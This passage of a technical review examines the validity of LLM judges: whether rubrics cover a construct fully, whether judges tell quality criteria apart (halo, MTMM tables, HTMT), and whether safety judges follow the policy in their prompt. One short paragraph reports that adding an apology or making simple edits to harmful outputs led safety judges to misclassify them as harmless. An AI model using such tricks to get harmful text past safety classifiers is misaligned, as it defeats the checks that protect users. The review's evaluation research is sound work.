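Lawshe's ratio can show that an item does not belong, but not that one is missing, because the panel votes only on items that someone has written. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) show this for rubrics used with LLM judges. They took 60 rubrics that human experts had written for professional and computing tasks and damaged half the criteria in each in a known way. The average ratio fell by about 0.7 when they made criteria easy to satisfy without doing the task well, but held steady when they deleted criteria. For example, if five criteria cover five parts of consistency and each has a ratio of 0.8, deleting three of them leaves the average at 0.8.

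The "experts" who voted were five personas that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, generated for each task, so the ratios reflect one model's opinions. The deletion result does not depend on who votes, but another of the study's findings does. In 10 of the 48 original rubrics that allowed a comparison, the criteria with more weight tended to be those the panel considered less essential. If the panel is right, a rubric can mention everything that matters and still give most of the marks for something else. Some of these 10 results may be noise, since five voters can produce only six different ratios.

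To find what a rubric omits, someone needs a list of the construct's parts that does not come from that rubric. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) used expert rubrics as such lists for due diligence, the checks that lawyers make before a deal. There were four tasks, and an expert had written a rubric of 58 to 73 criteria for each. The researchers gave GPT-5.6 each task and its documents, but not the expert's rubric, and asked it once for a rubric. The model's rubrics covered about 78% of the expert's requirements on average, but only 66% for a review of a company's governance. A judge that used the model's rubric would not have assessed the rest.

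A more elaborate search, which went through the documents by contract provision, by company or person, and by stated fact, raised coverage to 88%, but it produced 336 to 478 candidate rubric criteria per task, far more than anyone would want to use. When the system kept only the 60 it ranked highest, coverage fell to 35%, even though a different 60 from the same pool would have covered 88%. This was partly because the ranking rule favoured candidates that resembled many others, so it could fill the list with near-duplicates. These percentages are rough, since GPT-5.6 also decided which rubric criteria matched and no person checked its decisions.

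Adding rubric criteria also has a drawback. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, notes that a judge can ignore any quality the rubric leaves out, but that a longer rubric gives the scores more ways to interfere with one another. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) documents this interference, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion changes with the other criteria in the prompt, even though the answer stays the same.

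### Fluency under four sets of instructions

The SummEval instructions that Chehbouni and colleagues compared also differ in how much of fluency they cover.

| Instructions | Unit | Parts of fluency named | Scale | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval's human annotators | Individual sentences | Grammar, good writing | 1–5 | Five summaries together |
| Paper with its own definition | Whole summary | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice, sentence structure | 1–3 | One summary at a time |
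| Paper with SummEval's definition | Individual sentences | Grammar, good writing | 1–5 and 1–100 | One summary at a time |
| Paper with no definition | Whole summary | None | 1–10, or a choice of A or B | One summary at a time, or a pair |

The paper with its own definition of fluency names more parts than SummEval does, but its definition also covers qualities that SummEval scores separately. A summary must be "easy to read and follow" to earn the top score, so one with flawless sentences in a confusing order would not earn it, even though SummEval scores sentence order under coherence. The three-point scale also merges distinctions that the human annotators made, since summaries they rated 4 and 5 may both get a 3. Without a definition, the model judges whatever it associates with the word "fluency".

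The numbers assigned to a rubric's levels can affect a judge's scores. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of a rubric's levels while keeping their definitions, then converted the judges' scores back to the original scale. The converted ratings shifted, although a judge that relied only on the definitions would have given the same ratings, apart from random variation. On SummEval, GPT-4o-mini's ratings shifted the most. A judge may therefore rate fluency differently out of 5 than out of 100, even after the scores are converted to the same scale.

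Copying the human annotators' instructions would remove these differences, but a written rubric may contain only part of the standard that people apply. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that judges matched human raters best where a rubric level described something visible in the text, and less well where its meaning seemed to depend on an unwritten convention. For instance, people who rate essays by learners of English may compare each essay with others by learners, while a judge that has only the rubric may compare it with English prose in general. The paper does not establish that missing conventions are the cause, because a shared reluctance to give top marks could produce the same pattern.

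Rubrics also often leave out how to weigh one quality against another. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gave six open-weight models pairs of answers with known results on five yes-or-no rubric criteria. It instructed the models to defer when each answer was better on at least one criterion. The models correctly handled pairs that tied and pairs in which one answer was at least as good on every criterion. But without extended reasoning, they named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 pairs where they should have deferred, depending on the model. Reasoning helped them follow the rule, but it cannot supply a weighting that the rubric's writer never chose. An editor who asks for one overall verdict on accuracy and brevity gets the model's own weighting of the two unless the prompt specifies one.

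### Contested constructs and stated standards

Lawshe's procedure assumes that the experts have the same construct in mind, but for hate speech they may not. Some definitions include attacks on a religion, others cover only attacks on groups of people, and some require an intention to stir up hatred. If half the panel rates "ridicules a religious doctrine" as essential, the ratio is 0, which does not distinguish a poor item from a panel split between two definitions.

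Jacobs and Wallach discuss this problem for fairness, which they call an essentially contested construct. They argue that computer scientists who seem to disagree about the right formula for fairness actually disagree about what fairness is. Better measurement cannot settle this disagreement, because each side wants to measure a different thing.

Researchers have proposed LLM judges as substitutes for human annotators of hate speech and political affiliation. Chehbouni and colleagues object that LLM judges tend to agree with one another more than people do, so replacing people with them risks hiding informative disagreement. When people disagree about what a construct covers, high agreement among LLM judges may only mean that they share an unstated definition. A platform can avoid part of the problem by writing down its definition and claiming only that the scores measure hate speech under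 its own rules. Critics can then dispute the rules separately from the judge's mistakes in applying them.

In German law examinations, students write a legal opinion on a set of facts, and examiners grade it from 0 to 18. In *SoK*, a review of how people and models grade such answers, Nagl (2026) cites a mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts using a sample solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average. German examination law allows each examiner to set their own standard for a task, but they must then apply it equally to every script.

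Nagl adopts this legal view for automatic graders. A grade applies a stated standard to an answer that may legitimately differ from the reference answer, and the grade must come with reasons.

Under the legal standard, an examiner must not mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong or penalize the same error twice, and a rubric can easily miss these demands. Suppose a student wrongly concludes that two people have a contract, then correctly works out what the seller would owe under it. In the reference answer there is no contract, so a rubric copied from it would give no credit for the later steps, even though the exam also tests whether students reason soundly from a position they have taken. Nagl finds that writing a rubric for the specific task improves LLM judges' agreement with human graders more than anything else does. But no study in the review had tested an automatic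 grader on defensible alternatives or on errors that follow from earlier ones. A judge could agree well with examiners and still misgrade such answers if the sample contained few of them.

The coverage a grade needs depends on what the grade is for. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, gives its judge a reference solution and a rubric with ten parts, including the correctness of the result and terminology. Seven of the parts follow the prescribed steps of a legal opinion and carry 90 of the 100 points. Those seven alone rank the tested AI systems in the same order as all ten. The other three are therefore unnecessary for ranking these systems, but a student would still want to know if their terminology was poor.

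### Testing what the model responds to

A complete rubric helps only if the judge's verdicts depend on how well the text meets it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a simple method could predict judges' verdicts better than chance from the rubric's wording alone. This may mean that verdicts depend partly on the wording rather than the answers. But some criteria are hard to meet, and even a perfect judge would reject most answers on those, which would also make its verdicts predictable. A more direct test is to keep the rubric fixed, change the text, and check whether the verdicts change.

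Chen and colleagues, who also showed how far surface form predicts benchmark labels, built such a test for one construct: whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. They edited sentences in two ways. Some edits preserve the construct, such as putting the same claim in a more formal style. Others change it by making the sentence claim more. For a judge *J*, a sentence *x* and the edited sentence *Tx*, they calculate

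*S* = P(*J*(*x*) = *J*(*Tx*)), over edits that preserve the construct

*R* = P(*J*(*x*) ≠ *J*(*Tx*)), over edits that change the construct

*S* is how often the verdict stays the same when it should, and *R* is how often it changes when it should. A valid judge scores close to 1 on both. A judge that gives every sentence the same verdict has *S* = 1 and *R* = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has *S* = 0 and *R* = 1. Both judges average 0.5 though neither measures anything, so Chen and colleagues report the two numbers separately. Checks for bias towards long or nicely formatted answers measure only *S*, so a judge that always gives the same verdict would pass them all.

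The test requires a decision about which edits change the construct. If a model makes that decision, the test may exclude exactly the changes that models fail to detect. This happened in an early version, when a checking model rejected all 12 edits that made a claim more certain, each time identifying the change but classifying it as unimportant. The researchers therefore left the decision to people. One family of models wrote the edits, another checked that the facts had stayed the same, and a third supplied the judges. Three annotators compared the two sentences in each of 478 pairs, without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supported.

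On average, two annotators agreed on 85.2% of pairs. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance to drop any type of edit on which agreement fell below 75%. They also dropped individual edits that most annotators did not read as intended. This left 246 edits that changed the construct and 96 that preserved it.

The judges graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers used a cut-off to turn the grades into verdicts. A more sensitive cut-off makes the verdict change more often after both kinds of edit, so the researchers compared the judges at cut-offs that kept *S* at 0.90 or above. Across seven judges and four domains, *S* averaged 0.945, partly because of that choice of cut-off, and *R* averaged 0.319. At this level of stability, the judges missed about two-thirds of the changes that people had confirmed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest *R*, at 0.561, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had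 the lowest, at 0.093.

The table shows *R* for each type of edit. The invented examples all alter the same sentence: "When new, the filter may have lowered lead in the tap water of some older homes." Edits to scope make the claim cover more cases, and edits to strength make it more certain or emphatic.

| Edit | Example | Kind | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier | "some" becomes "all" | Scope | 0.445 |
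| Extension to a neighbouring domain | "tap water" becomes "tap and well water" | Scope | 0.445 |
| Removed condition | "When new" disappears | Strength | 0.379 |
| One observation stated as a general truth | "may have lowered" becomes "may lower" | Scope | 0.358 |
| Wider population | "older homes" becomes "homes" | Scope | 0.299 |
| Added intensifier | "lowered" becomes "markedly lowered" | Strength | 0.235 |
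| Removed hedge | "may have lowered" becomes "lowered" | Strength | 0.210 |

On average, the judges detected 38.3% of the edits to scope and 26.2% of the edits to strength, a difference of 12.1 percentage points (interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges detected a larger share of the scope edits, though for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.3 points. The size of the edits does not explain the difference, since both kinds changed a sentence's length by about 5%.

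### Certainty as an underrepresented part

This pattern looks like construct underrepresentation. Overclaiming includes both generalizing to too many cases and stating claims too firmly, and the judges' scores reflect excessive firmness less. If the editor's judge behaved like the average one here, removing a hedge would change its verdict in about 21 of 100 cases, compared with 5 or 6 for harmless edits. Most summaries that turned "may" into "will" would get through, and the editor's scores for overclaiming would barely measure one common form of it.

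It is less certain exactly which kinds of edit the judges miss. They noticed removed conditions, which count as edits to strength, more often than two of the four types of edit to scope. Chen and colleagues' division into strength and scope explains 40% of the variation between types of edit. A regrouping they tried afterwards, which separates edits to explicit statements of scope from edits to markers of certainty and degree, explains 50%. The judges may therefore be overlooking specific words, such as "may" and "markedly", rather than certainty in general.

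It is also unclear whether the gap comes from the instructions or the model. An editor could find out by adding a line to the prompt that tells the judge to compare hedges and conditions with the evidence, then repeating the test. If *R* for strength rose to the level for scope, the original instructions were incomplete. If it stayed low, the model would be failing to apply a rubric that covers the point.

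The test may make language models look like worse judges than they are. It counts a change as missed if the judge lowers its grade without crossing the cut-off. All seven judges were also small or inexpensive models for 2026, and Chehbouni and colleagues suspect that a model's skill at a task affects its content validity as a judge of that task, so stronger models might do better. But the test probably also understates the judges' instability, because only three types of harmless edit (changes of format, style and word order) passed the annotators' check.

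Both types of harmless edit that failed the check made sentences longer. One type added a phrase that restated something already named, and the three annotators disagreed about whether this changed the claim, even though the construct had been chosen for its clear boundaries. One annotator consistently held that describing a thing more precisely changes what the sentence says about it.

The results cover one construct and one set of edits, all to scientific claims in English. The method should transfer to any construct for which people can agree on how a small edit changes it. Consistency is a good candidate, since a wrong figure plainly makes a summary less faithful to its article. The method suits helpfulness poorly, because cutting a paragraph of background from an answer may help an expert but confuse a beginner.

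## Discriminant validity and telling qualities apart

Even when a rubric lists every part of a construct, a judge's scores for those parts may all reflect one opinion. If the judge forms a general impression of a summary and scores fluency, relevance and consistency close to that impression, the three scores lack discriminant validity, and an editor learns little more from them than from a single score.

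Discriminant validity requires an LLM judge's scores on different rubric criteria to differ when the qualities differ. A fluent summary that misses the point, for example, should score high on fluency and low on relevance. Scores also should not depend on anything outside the construct, which may include length, formatting or tone, depending on what is being judged. Chen and colleagues point out that putting a claim in a more formal style should affect a verdict on its tone but not a verdict on whether it overclaims.

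Neither form requires a correlation of zero. Good writers tend to be both fluent and relevant, so even a perfect judge's scores for fluency and relevance would correlate. It is hard to know how much correlation to expect.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. When summaries are being judged, the traits are qualities such as fluency, and the methods are the raters. The table helps show whether two sets of scores agree because they measure the same quality or because they come from the same rater.

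Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, filled in such a table for SummEval. Human experts and G-Eval, a method of prompting GPT-4 to score text, rated summaries written by 17 systems. The researchers then compared how the scores ranked the systems. This is the part of their table that covers fluency and relevance:

| | Experts: fluency | Experts: relevance | Judge: fluency | Judge: relevance |
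|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: fluency | (0.97) | | | |
| Experts: relevance | 0.59 | (0.97) | | |
| Judge: fluency | **0.60** | 0.72 | (0.97) | |
| Judge: relevance | 0.71 | **0.76** | 0.69 | (0.96) |

The figures in parentheses are reliabilities, and they are the highest in the table, as they should be. The others are values of Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that two sets of scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The bold figures compare the experts' scores with the judge's on the same quality. Both are well above zero, which is evidence of convergent validity.

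For discriminant validity, each bold figure should exceed the correlations between different qualities. Relevance passes, since 0.76 is higher than all four of them. Fluency fails because the judge's fluency scores correlate at 0.60 with the experts' fluency ratings, but at 0.72 with the experts' relevance ratings and 0.69 with the judge's own relevance scores. A user who looked only at the bold figures would have concluded that the judge measured both qualities fairly well.

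On its own, the fluency result could be due to chance, because the gap between 0.60 and 0.72 amounts to about eight of the 136 pairs that seventeen systems form. But coherence shows the same problem. The judge's coherence scores correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but at 0.75 with their fluency ratings and 0.75 with their relevance ratings. Xiao and colleagues contrast the judge with SummaQA, an older automatic measure that checks whether a program can answer questions about the article from the summary. SummaQA agreed with the experts on consistency slightly less than the judge did, but it responded only to consistency, so they consider it the more desirable measure of consistency.

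The experts also had trouble telling the qualities apart. When Xiao and colleagues compared the three experts, each expert's coherence and relevance ratings correlated at 0.65 to 0.71, nearly as strongly as two experts' ratings of the same quality did. A statistical model with four separate qualities fitted the ratings well, but it estimated the correlation between coherence and relevance at 0.86. A developer who tunes a judge to match these ratings may teach it to conflate the two qualities.

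*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the same checks on a larger scale, to six personality traits in language models that play users with assigned personalities. One of its three methods was an LLM judge that scored open-ended answers. Two methods agreed on a trait better than chance in 99% of 360 tests. That agreement also exceeded the correlations with other traits, both across methods and within one, in only 68% of the tests. Respectfulness and emotional volatility passed every test, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity did worst. These last two traits plausibly go together in real people, so some of the failures may come from a real correlation between them and not from the methods.

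### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

*A New Criterion for Assessing Discriminant Validity in Variance-Based Structural Equation Modeling* (Henseler, Ringle and Sarstedt, 2015) introduced a simpler statistic, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT). HTMT divides the average correlation between questions about different qualities by the typical correlation between questions about the same quality. It needs only one rater, provided the rater answers several questions about each quality.

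Suppose that a judge answers several questions about each summary's fluency and several about its relevance. Two fluency questions correlate at 0.80 on average, two relevance questions at 0.90, and a fluency question with a relevance question at 0.72. Then

HTMT = 0.72 / √(0.80 × 0.90) ≈ 0.85

If fluency and relevance were the same thing, questions about different qualities would correlate about as strongly as questions about the same one, and the ratio would be close to 1. Researchers usually treat 0.85 as the upper limit, so this judge only just separates the two. The ratio corrects for noise much as Spearman's formula does, so a correlation of 0.72 between qualities gives a ratio of 0.76 if questions about the same quality correlate at 0.95, but 0.96 if they correlate at 0.75.

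*HTMT2* (Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler, 2021) modified the ratio because the original assumes that every question reflects its quality equally strongly, which is unlikely in most studies. With scores from a single judge, both versions are high whether the judge confuses the qualities or accurately scores qualities that really do occur together, so neither can distinguish the two cases.

### Five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

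In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) examined whether judges distinguish between rubric criteria on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that people had asked chatbots. A judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's answer to the same question. The four judges were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-Turbo from OpenAI, and the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B.

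The rubric had five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For each one, the judge chose among five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It then considered how much each criterion should matter for that question and gave an overall verdict on the same scale. The prompt included an instruction not to mix criteria.

If the judge follows this procedure, its five criterion scores should largely determine its overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues tested this with a regression. For judgment *i*, with overall verdict *o*ᵢ and criterion scores *f*ᵢ₁ to *f*ᵢ₅,

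*o*ᵢ = β₀ + β₁*f*ᵢ₁ + β₂*f*ᵢ₂ + … + β₅*f*ᵢ₅ + εᵢ

Each β is the weight of one criterion, and ε is what the criteria do not explain. A second version added squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a more complicated way. The table gives the share of variance in overall verdicts that each version explained. Ranges cover two sets of judged models.

| Judge | Explained, simple version | Explained, with squares and products | Unexplained |
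|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70% | 74% | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 52% | 55% | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 46% | 48% | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 37–38% | 39–40% | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26% | 29% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 7–10% | 10–13% | 87–90% |

Some of the unexplained variance comes from the regression's fixed weights. The judges were instructed to choose new weights for each question, but the regression uses one set for all 500. Suppose a judge decides half the questions on correctness alone and the other half on style alone. If correctness and style scores are unrelated, the regression leaves 50% of the variance unexplained even though every verdict follows the rubric. With five unrelated criteria that each decide a fifth of the questions, it leaves 80% unexplained. For DeepSeek without reasoning, the unexplained share is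 higher than even in this extreme case.

Software failures may account for part of DeepSeek's result. When the researchers' program could not find a verdict in a judge's output, it recorded "no preference". This happened for 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's scores on the first two sets of models. But it happened for less than 1% of QwQ's scores on the second set, and more than half of the variance in QwQ's verdicts was still unexplained.

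The criteria also failed to separate, with rank correlations above 0.93 for most pairs when averaged over the four judges. Varying weights are therefore a poor explanation for the unexplained share, at least if single verdicts correlate that strongly. In the example with two criteria, a correlation of 0.93 would reduce that share from 50% to 3.5%, because it would hardly matter which criterion decided a question.

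Feuer and colleagues combined several statistics into a validity index. For each criterion they calculated

*A* = (α − 0.70) / 0.25

*C* = CLR − 1

*H* = 1 − HTMT / 0.85

and replaced any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. Here α is Cronbach's alpha across the benchmark's questions, and HTMT is the criterion's average ratio with the other four. CLR, the cross-loading ratio, is how strongly the criterion's scores reflect their own underlying factor, divided by the strongest link to any other factor. With φ as the share of judgments that are missing or unusable, the criterion's validity is

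*V* = (1 − φ) × (*A*/2 + *CH*/(*C* + *H*))

The last term is half the harmonic mean of *C* and *H*, which is low if either is low. The overall index is the average of *V* over the five criteria.

The index scores criteria too highly when the judge cannot tell them apart. At an HTMT of 0.85 or more, *H* is 0 and the last term disappears, but a criterion with an alpha of 0.95 and no missing scores still gets a *V* of 0.5. A high alpha is also easy to reach with 500 questions, since an average correlation of only 0.02 between them gives 0.91. The components are more informative than the total. For example, conciseness did well on the index, but Feuer and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that the judges ignored it in their overall verdicts.

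None of these problems is visible on the benchmark's leaderboard. Arena-Hard Auto converts the verdicts into wins and losses, counts a strong preference three times as heavily as a weak one, and gives each model a single rating, as the Elo system does for chess players. If *s* is a model's rating, the estimated probability that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

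Giving each model a single score forces the results into a consistent order. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, regardless of how the judge would compare A and C directly. After the verdicts were converted to scores, the simple regression explained 99.8% of the variance in the rankings, so the inconsistency among individual verdicts no longer appeared.

Part of this improvement is legitimate, because averaging over 500 questions reduces random noise. But each set contained only about a dozen models, and a regression with five criteria can closely fit so few points almost regardless of what the criteria measure. The 99.8% is therefore not evidence that the judge followed its rubric. Someone looking for correct answers also could not tell from a model's rating whether it ranked highly because of its style.

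### Texts that are good in several ways

The correlations of 0.93 could arise even if the judges told the criteria apart. The first set of models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to a version of GPT-4. A careful human reader would probably also rank GPT-4 far above OPT-125M for correctness, completeness and style. When texts differ this much in overall quality, even a perfect judge's scores for different criteria will be highly correlated.

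The rubric adds to the overlap. Its definition of correctness requires an answer to follow all the prompt's instructions, including those about style. Its definitions of correctness and conciseness also both include the remark that short answers typically score higher. A judge that gave similar scores for the two qualities might therefore be following the rubric.

One way to allow for real overlap between qualities is to measure how strongly they correlate when people rate the same texts. In Xiao and colleagues' full table, the average correlation over the six pairs of qualities is 0.52 for the experts and 0.71 for the GPT-4 judge. Noise in the experts' ratings cannot explain the difference, because their reliabilities are at least 0.97. The judge therefore seems to have merged the qualities more than the experts did, though by much less than 0.71 alone would suggest.

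### Halo in essay scores

In educational testing, halo is the tendency of a rater's general impression to influence scores for separate qualities. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to measure it after removing the overall quality that an essay's scores share. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the data, which limits the freedom to pick the analysis with the most striking result.

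Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model scored every essay three times on five competencies. All but one of the models also scored 1,400 English essays that two trained people had already marked. Sunkavalli estimated each essay's quality with a many-facet Rasch model, in which the chance of a higher score depends on the essay and the rater:

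log(P(score *k*) / P(score *k* − 1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

Here θ is the quality of the essay, α is the severity of the rater, δ is the difficulty of the competency, ρ allows for differences between repeated scorings, and τₖ is the difficulty of reaching score *k*. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, the most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest averaged 189 below them. Yet all twelve judges' scores had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, because a constant difference in scores does not affect a correlation.

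The model predicts a score for each competency, and the residual is the judge's score minus that prediction. If the model predicts 120 for both grammar and argument and a judge gives 160 for both, both residuals are 40. If residuals are often high or low together, they correlate, and Sunkavalli used their average correlation to measure halo. Before the adjustment, the judges' scores for different competencies correlated at 0.48 to 0.79. Afterwards the average correlation was 0.26, so much of the original correlation came from some essays being better than others.

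The registered plan compared this 0.26 with the halo of trained human raters. The Brazilian data did not identify individual raters, so the human figures came from two sets of English essays with separate scores for several traits. When Sunkavalli later had the judges score the same essays on the same traits, the result reversed.

| Comparison | Judges' halo | Human raters' halo |
|---|---|---|
| Registered: judges on Brazilian essays, people on English essays | Average 0.26, range 0.15–0.49 | 0.00–0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other; pooled 0.15 |
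| Same essays, first English set | Median 0.19, range 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, second English set | Median 0.37, range 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In the registered comparison, the judges showed more halo than people, but the difference exceeded the required margin of 0.10 by only 0.016. In the later check, no judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set.

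Differences between the essays and rubrics explain some of the reversal, since removing overall quality may remove more from one set of scores than from another. But the figures for the same human raters also rose, from at most 0.26 to at least 0.36, with no change in their scores. The only difference was that Sunkavalli now fitted the statistical model to people and judges together.

A likely explanation is that the statistical model estimates each essay's quality from the ratings of everyone included in it. When it includes only two people, a rater who likes an essay raises the estimate, which removes much of that rater's general impression from the residuals. When eleven judges are added, the estimate mostly follows their ratings. A person who has a higher opinion of an essay than the judges do will then have positive residuals on every trait, which counts as halo even if the person is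 right.

The first comparison may therefore have made people look too good, and the second may have penalized them for disagreeing with the judges. Sunkavalli treats the second as the better estimate but considers the question open until someone registers and runs a comparison on the same essays. Sunkavalli admits that the check might never have happened if the first result had gone the other way.

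### Changing one quality at a time

An experiment can avoid the problem of shared quality by damaging one quality of a text and checking which scores fall. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this with three early judges: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, an open model trained to evaluate text. They defined 11 qualities and 18 kinds of damage, such as spelling mistakes, sentences in the wrong order and facts that contradict the source. They had GPT-4 apply each kind to 1,000 texts. Forty people checked a sample, and with the most detailed definitions, their judgments of which qualities had been damaged matched what the researchers intended in 94.4% of cases.

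The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average score fell for four of the qualities.

| Damage | Grammaticality | Fluency | Coherence | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Contradicted facts | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Contradicting the source lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, though the grammar was no worse. In the bridge repairs example, a judge like this would mark the $14 million summary down for fluency as well as consistency, and the editor might send a well-written summary to be rewritten. Putting sentences in the wrong order hardly affected any score, even coherence.

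GPT-4 was better at lowering the scores that should have fallen but worse at keeping the others unchanged. More detailed definitions made almost no difference to GPT-3.5, except for unfamiliar terms such as "non-hallucination". Telling the judges to consider only the stated quality helped slightly and unreliably. The scores remained sensitive to grammar and contradictions even when the prompt named no quality, which suggests that these judges applied a default standard of good text to whatever they had to score.

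The damage was not always as selective as Hu and colleagues intended, since contradicting a fact can also make a text less coherent, but that cannot explain the fall in grammaticality. The judges are several generations old, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest. The test is still one of the clearest, because it does not depend on how qualities happen to correlate in a collection of texts.

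### Scoring criteria together or separately

If a judge scores all the criteria in one response, its first verdict can influence the rest. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this kind of influence, known as the halo effect, in human ratings in 1920. Researchers now often try to avoid it by asking a judge about one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* did in its main runs.

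Sunkavalli tested the remedy with six inexpensive judges on 125 of the Brazilian essays. Scoring each competency in a separate request cut the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16, and the halo fell for five of the six judges. Feuer and colleagues also tried scoring criteria separately. The models' ratings changed greatly, but the models' ranking stayed much the same.

Halo can fall without the judge distinguishing the qualities any better. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. When a judge gives all five scores in one response, a single random choice can raise or lower them together. Separate requests make the random variation independent, which weakens the correlations between scores even if the judge confuses the qualities as much as before. A better test would be whether separate requests make each score agree more closely with human ratings of the same competency and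 less closely with human ratings of the other four.

Scores can still overlap when each quality is scored in a separate request. Hu and colleagues asked for each quality separately, and the G-Eval judge in Xiao and colleagues' study used a different prompt for each, yet both studies found overlapping scores. Separate scoring also multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria.

### Length, formatting and tone

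Earlier research found that judges favour long answers, lists and bold type. More recent studies, including Norman and colleagues' on length and Chen and colleagues' on format and style, found weaker preferences.

Small average effects can hide large failures on particular texts. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a study in which adding an apology to unsafe text could make a safety judge classify it as harmless. In another study they cite, simple changes to harmful outputs made some safety judges misclassify up to 100% of them. These judges seem to treat refusal style as a sign of safety. That works on ordinary data, where a model that apologizes has usually declined to help, but it fails when harmful instructions follow the apology.

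Since length can be partly a sign of quality, it helps to compare the judge with people here too. In an invented example, a judge's consistency scores correlate at 0.40 with length, fact-checkers' scores correlate at 0.30 with length, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.60 with each other. The partial correlation between the judge's scores and length, which holds the fact-checkers' scores constant, is

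(0.40 − 0.60 × 0.30) / √((1 − 0.60²)(1 − 0.30²)) ≈ 0.29

Most of the relation between the model's scores and length remains among summaries that the fact-checkers rated equally. This suggests a length bias, but noise in the fact-checkers' ratings would also leave some of the relation in place. A clearer test would be to pad a summary without changing its claims and have the model score it again.

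### Safety judges with fixed priors

A judge can also confuse the construct in its instructions with a similar one from its training. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this with 13 judges, three of them specially trained to assess safety. What counts as unsafe varies between countries and uses, so platforms usually put their own policy in the judge's prompt. One platform may accept a request about alcohol that another forbids.

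The researchers began with a conventional safety policy and made two variants of it. One classified every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. The other classified any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for support services. On 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, these changes should have reversed more than 15% of the verdicts. On average, the judges changed about 5%. That figure includes any changes in the wrong direction, so the judges made at most about a third of the required changes.

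The judges could follow an unfamiliar policy when it had nothing to do with safety. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, most judges classified every example correctly. But when the examples were harmful in the ordinary sense and did not mention ball sports, Anthropic's Claude models and Cohere's Tiny Aya got 15% to 45% of them wrong. The judges could also use new facts. On 194 English prompts that contained recent slang or referred to recent events, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised their average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06.

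The word "safe" seems to be part of the problem. Alloula and colleagues kept the definitions but asked the judges to sort the prompts into classes 1 and 2, without mentioning safety. The judges then changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the two altered policies, and their accuracy improved, so they could evidently interpret the policies all along. Hu and colleagues had similarly suspected that GPT-3.5 relied more on the name of a quality than on its definition.

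A neutral label may therefore help when a platform's definition differs from the usual one. Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable judges may also be easier to mislead with false information. They tested the relabelling only on safety, so it might not help a judge separate fluency from relevance.

A standard agreement check could easily miss this failure. With the conventional policy, leaving the policy out of the prompt changed the judges' accuracy by at most 0.02. A platform therefore could not tell from high accuracy on such a benchmark whether the judge had applied the policy in its prompt or the one it had learned in training.

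## Predictive validity and later outcomes

Predictive validity is the extent to which a judge's scores predict the outcomes that the construct should predict. For example, if the construct is consistency, the scores should predict later requests for correction. The user of a judge has to specify an outcome that people can observe independently of the score. It may be which of several answers to a prompt is best, which of several models is best on average, or how much a model improves when trained on the scores. It may also be an event outside the text, such as whether a reader buys something. A judge can predict one of these outcomes well and another badly.

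The outcome also has to suit what the judge is meant to measure. *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval* (Thomas, Craswell and colleagues, 2026) points out that search users can be satisfied with incorrect answers and dissatisfied with correct ones. Satisfaction is therefore a reasonable outcome for testing a judge of helpfulness but a poor one for testing a judge of accuracy.

### Correlation across prompts and within them

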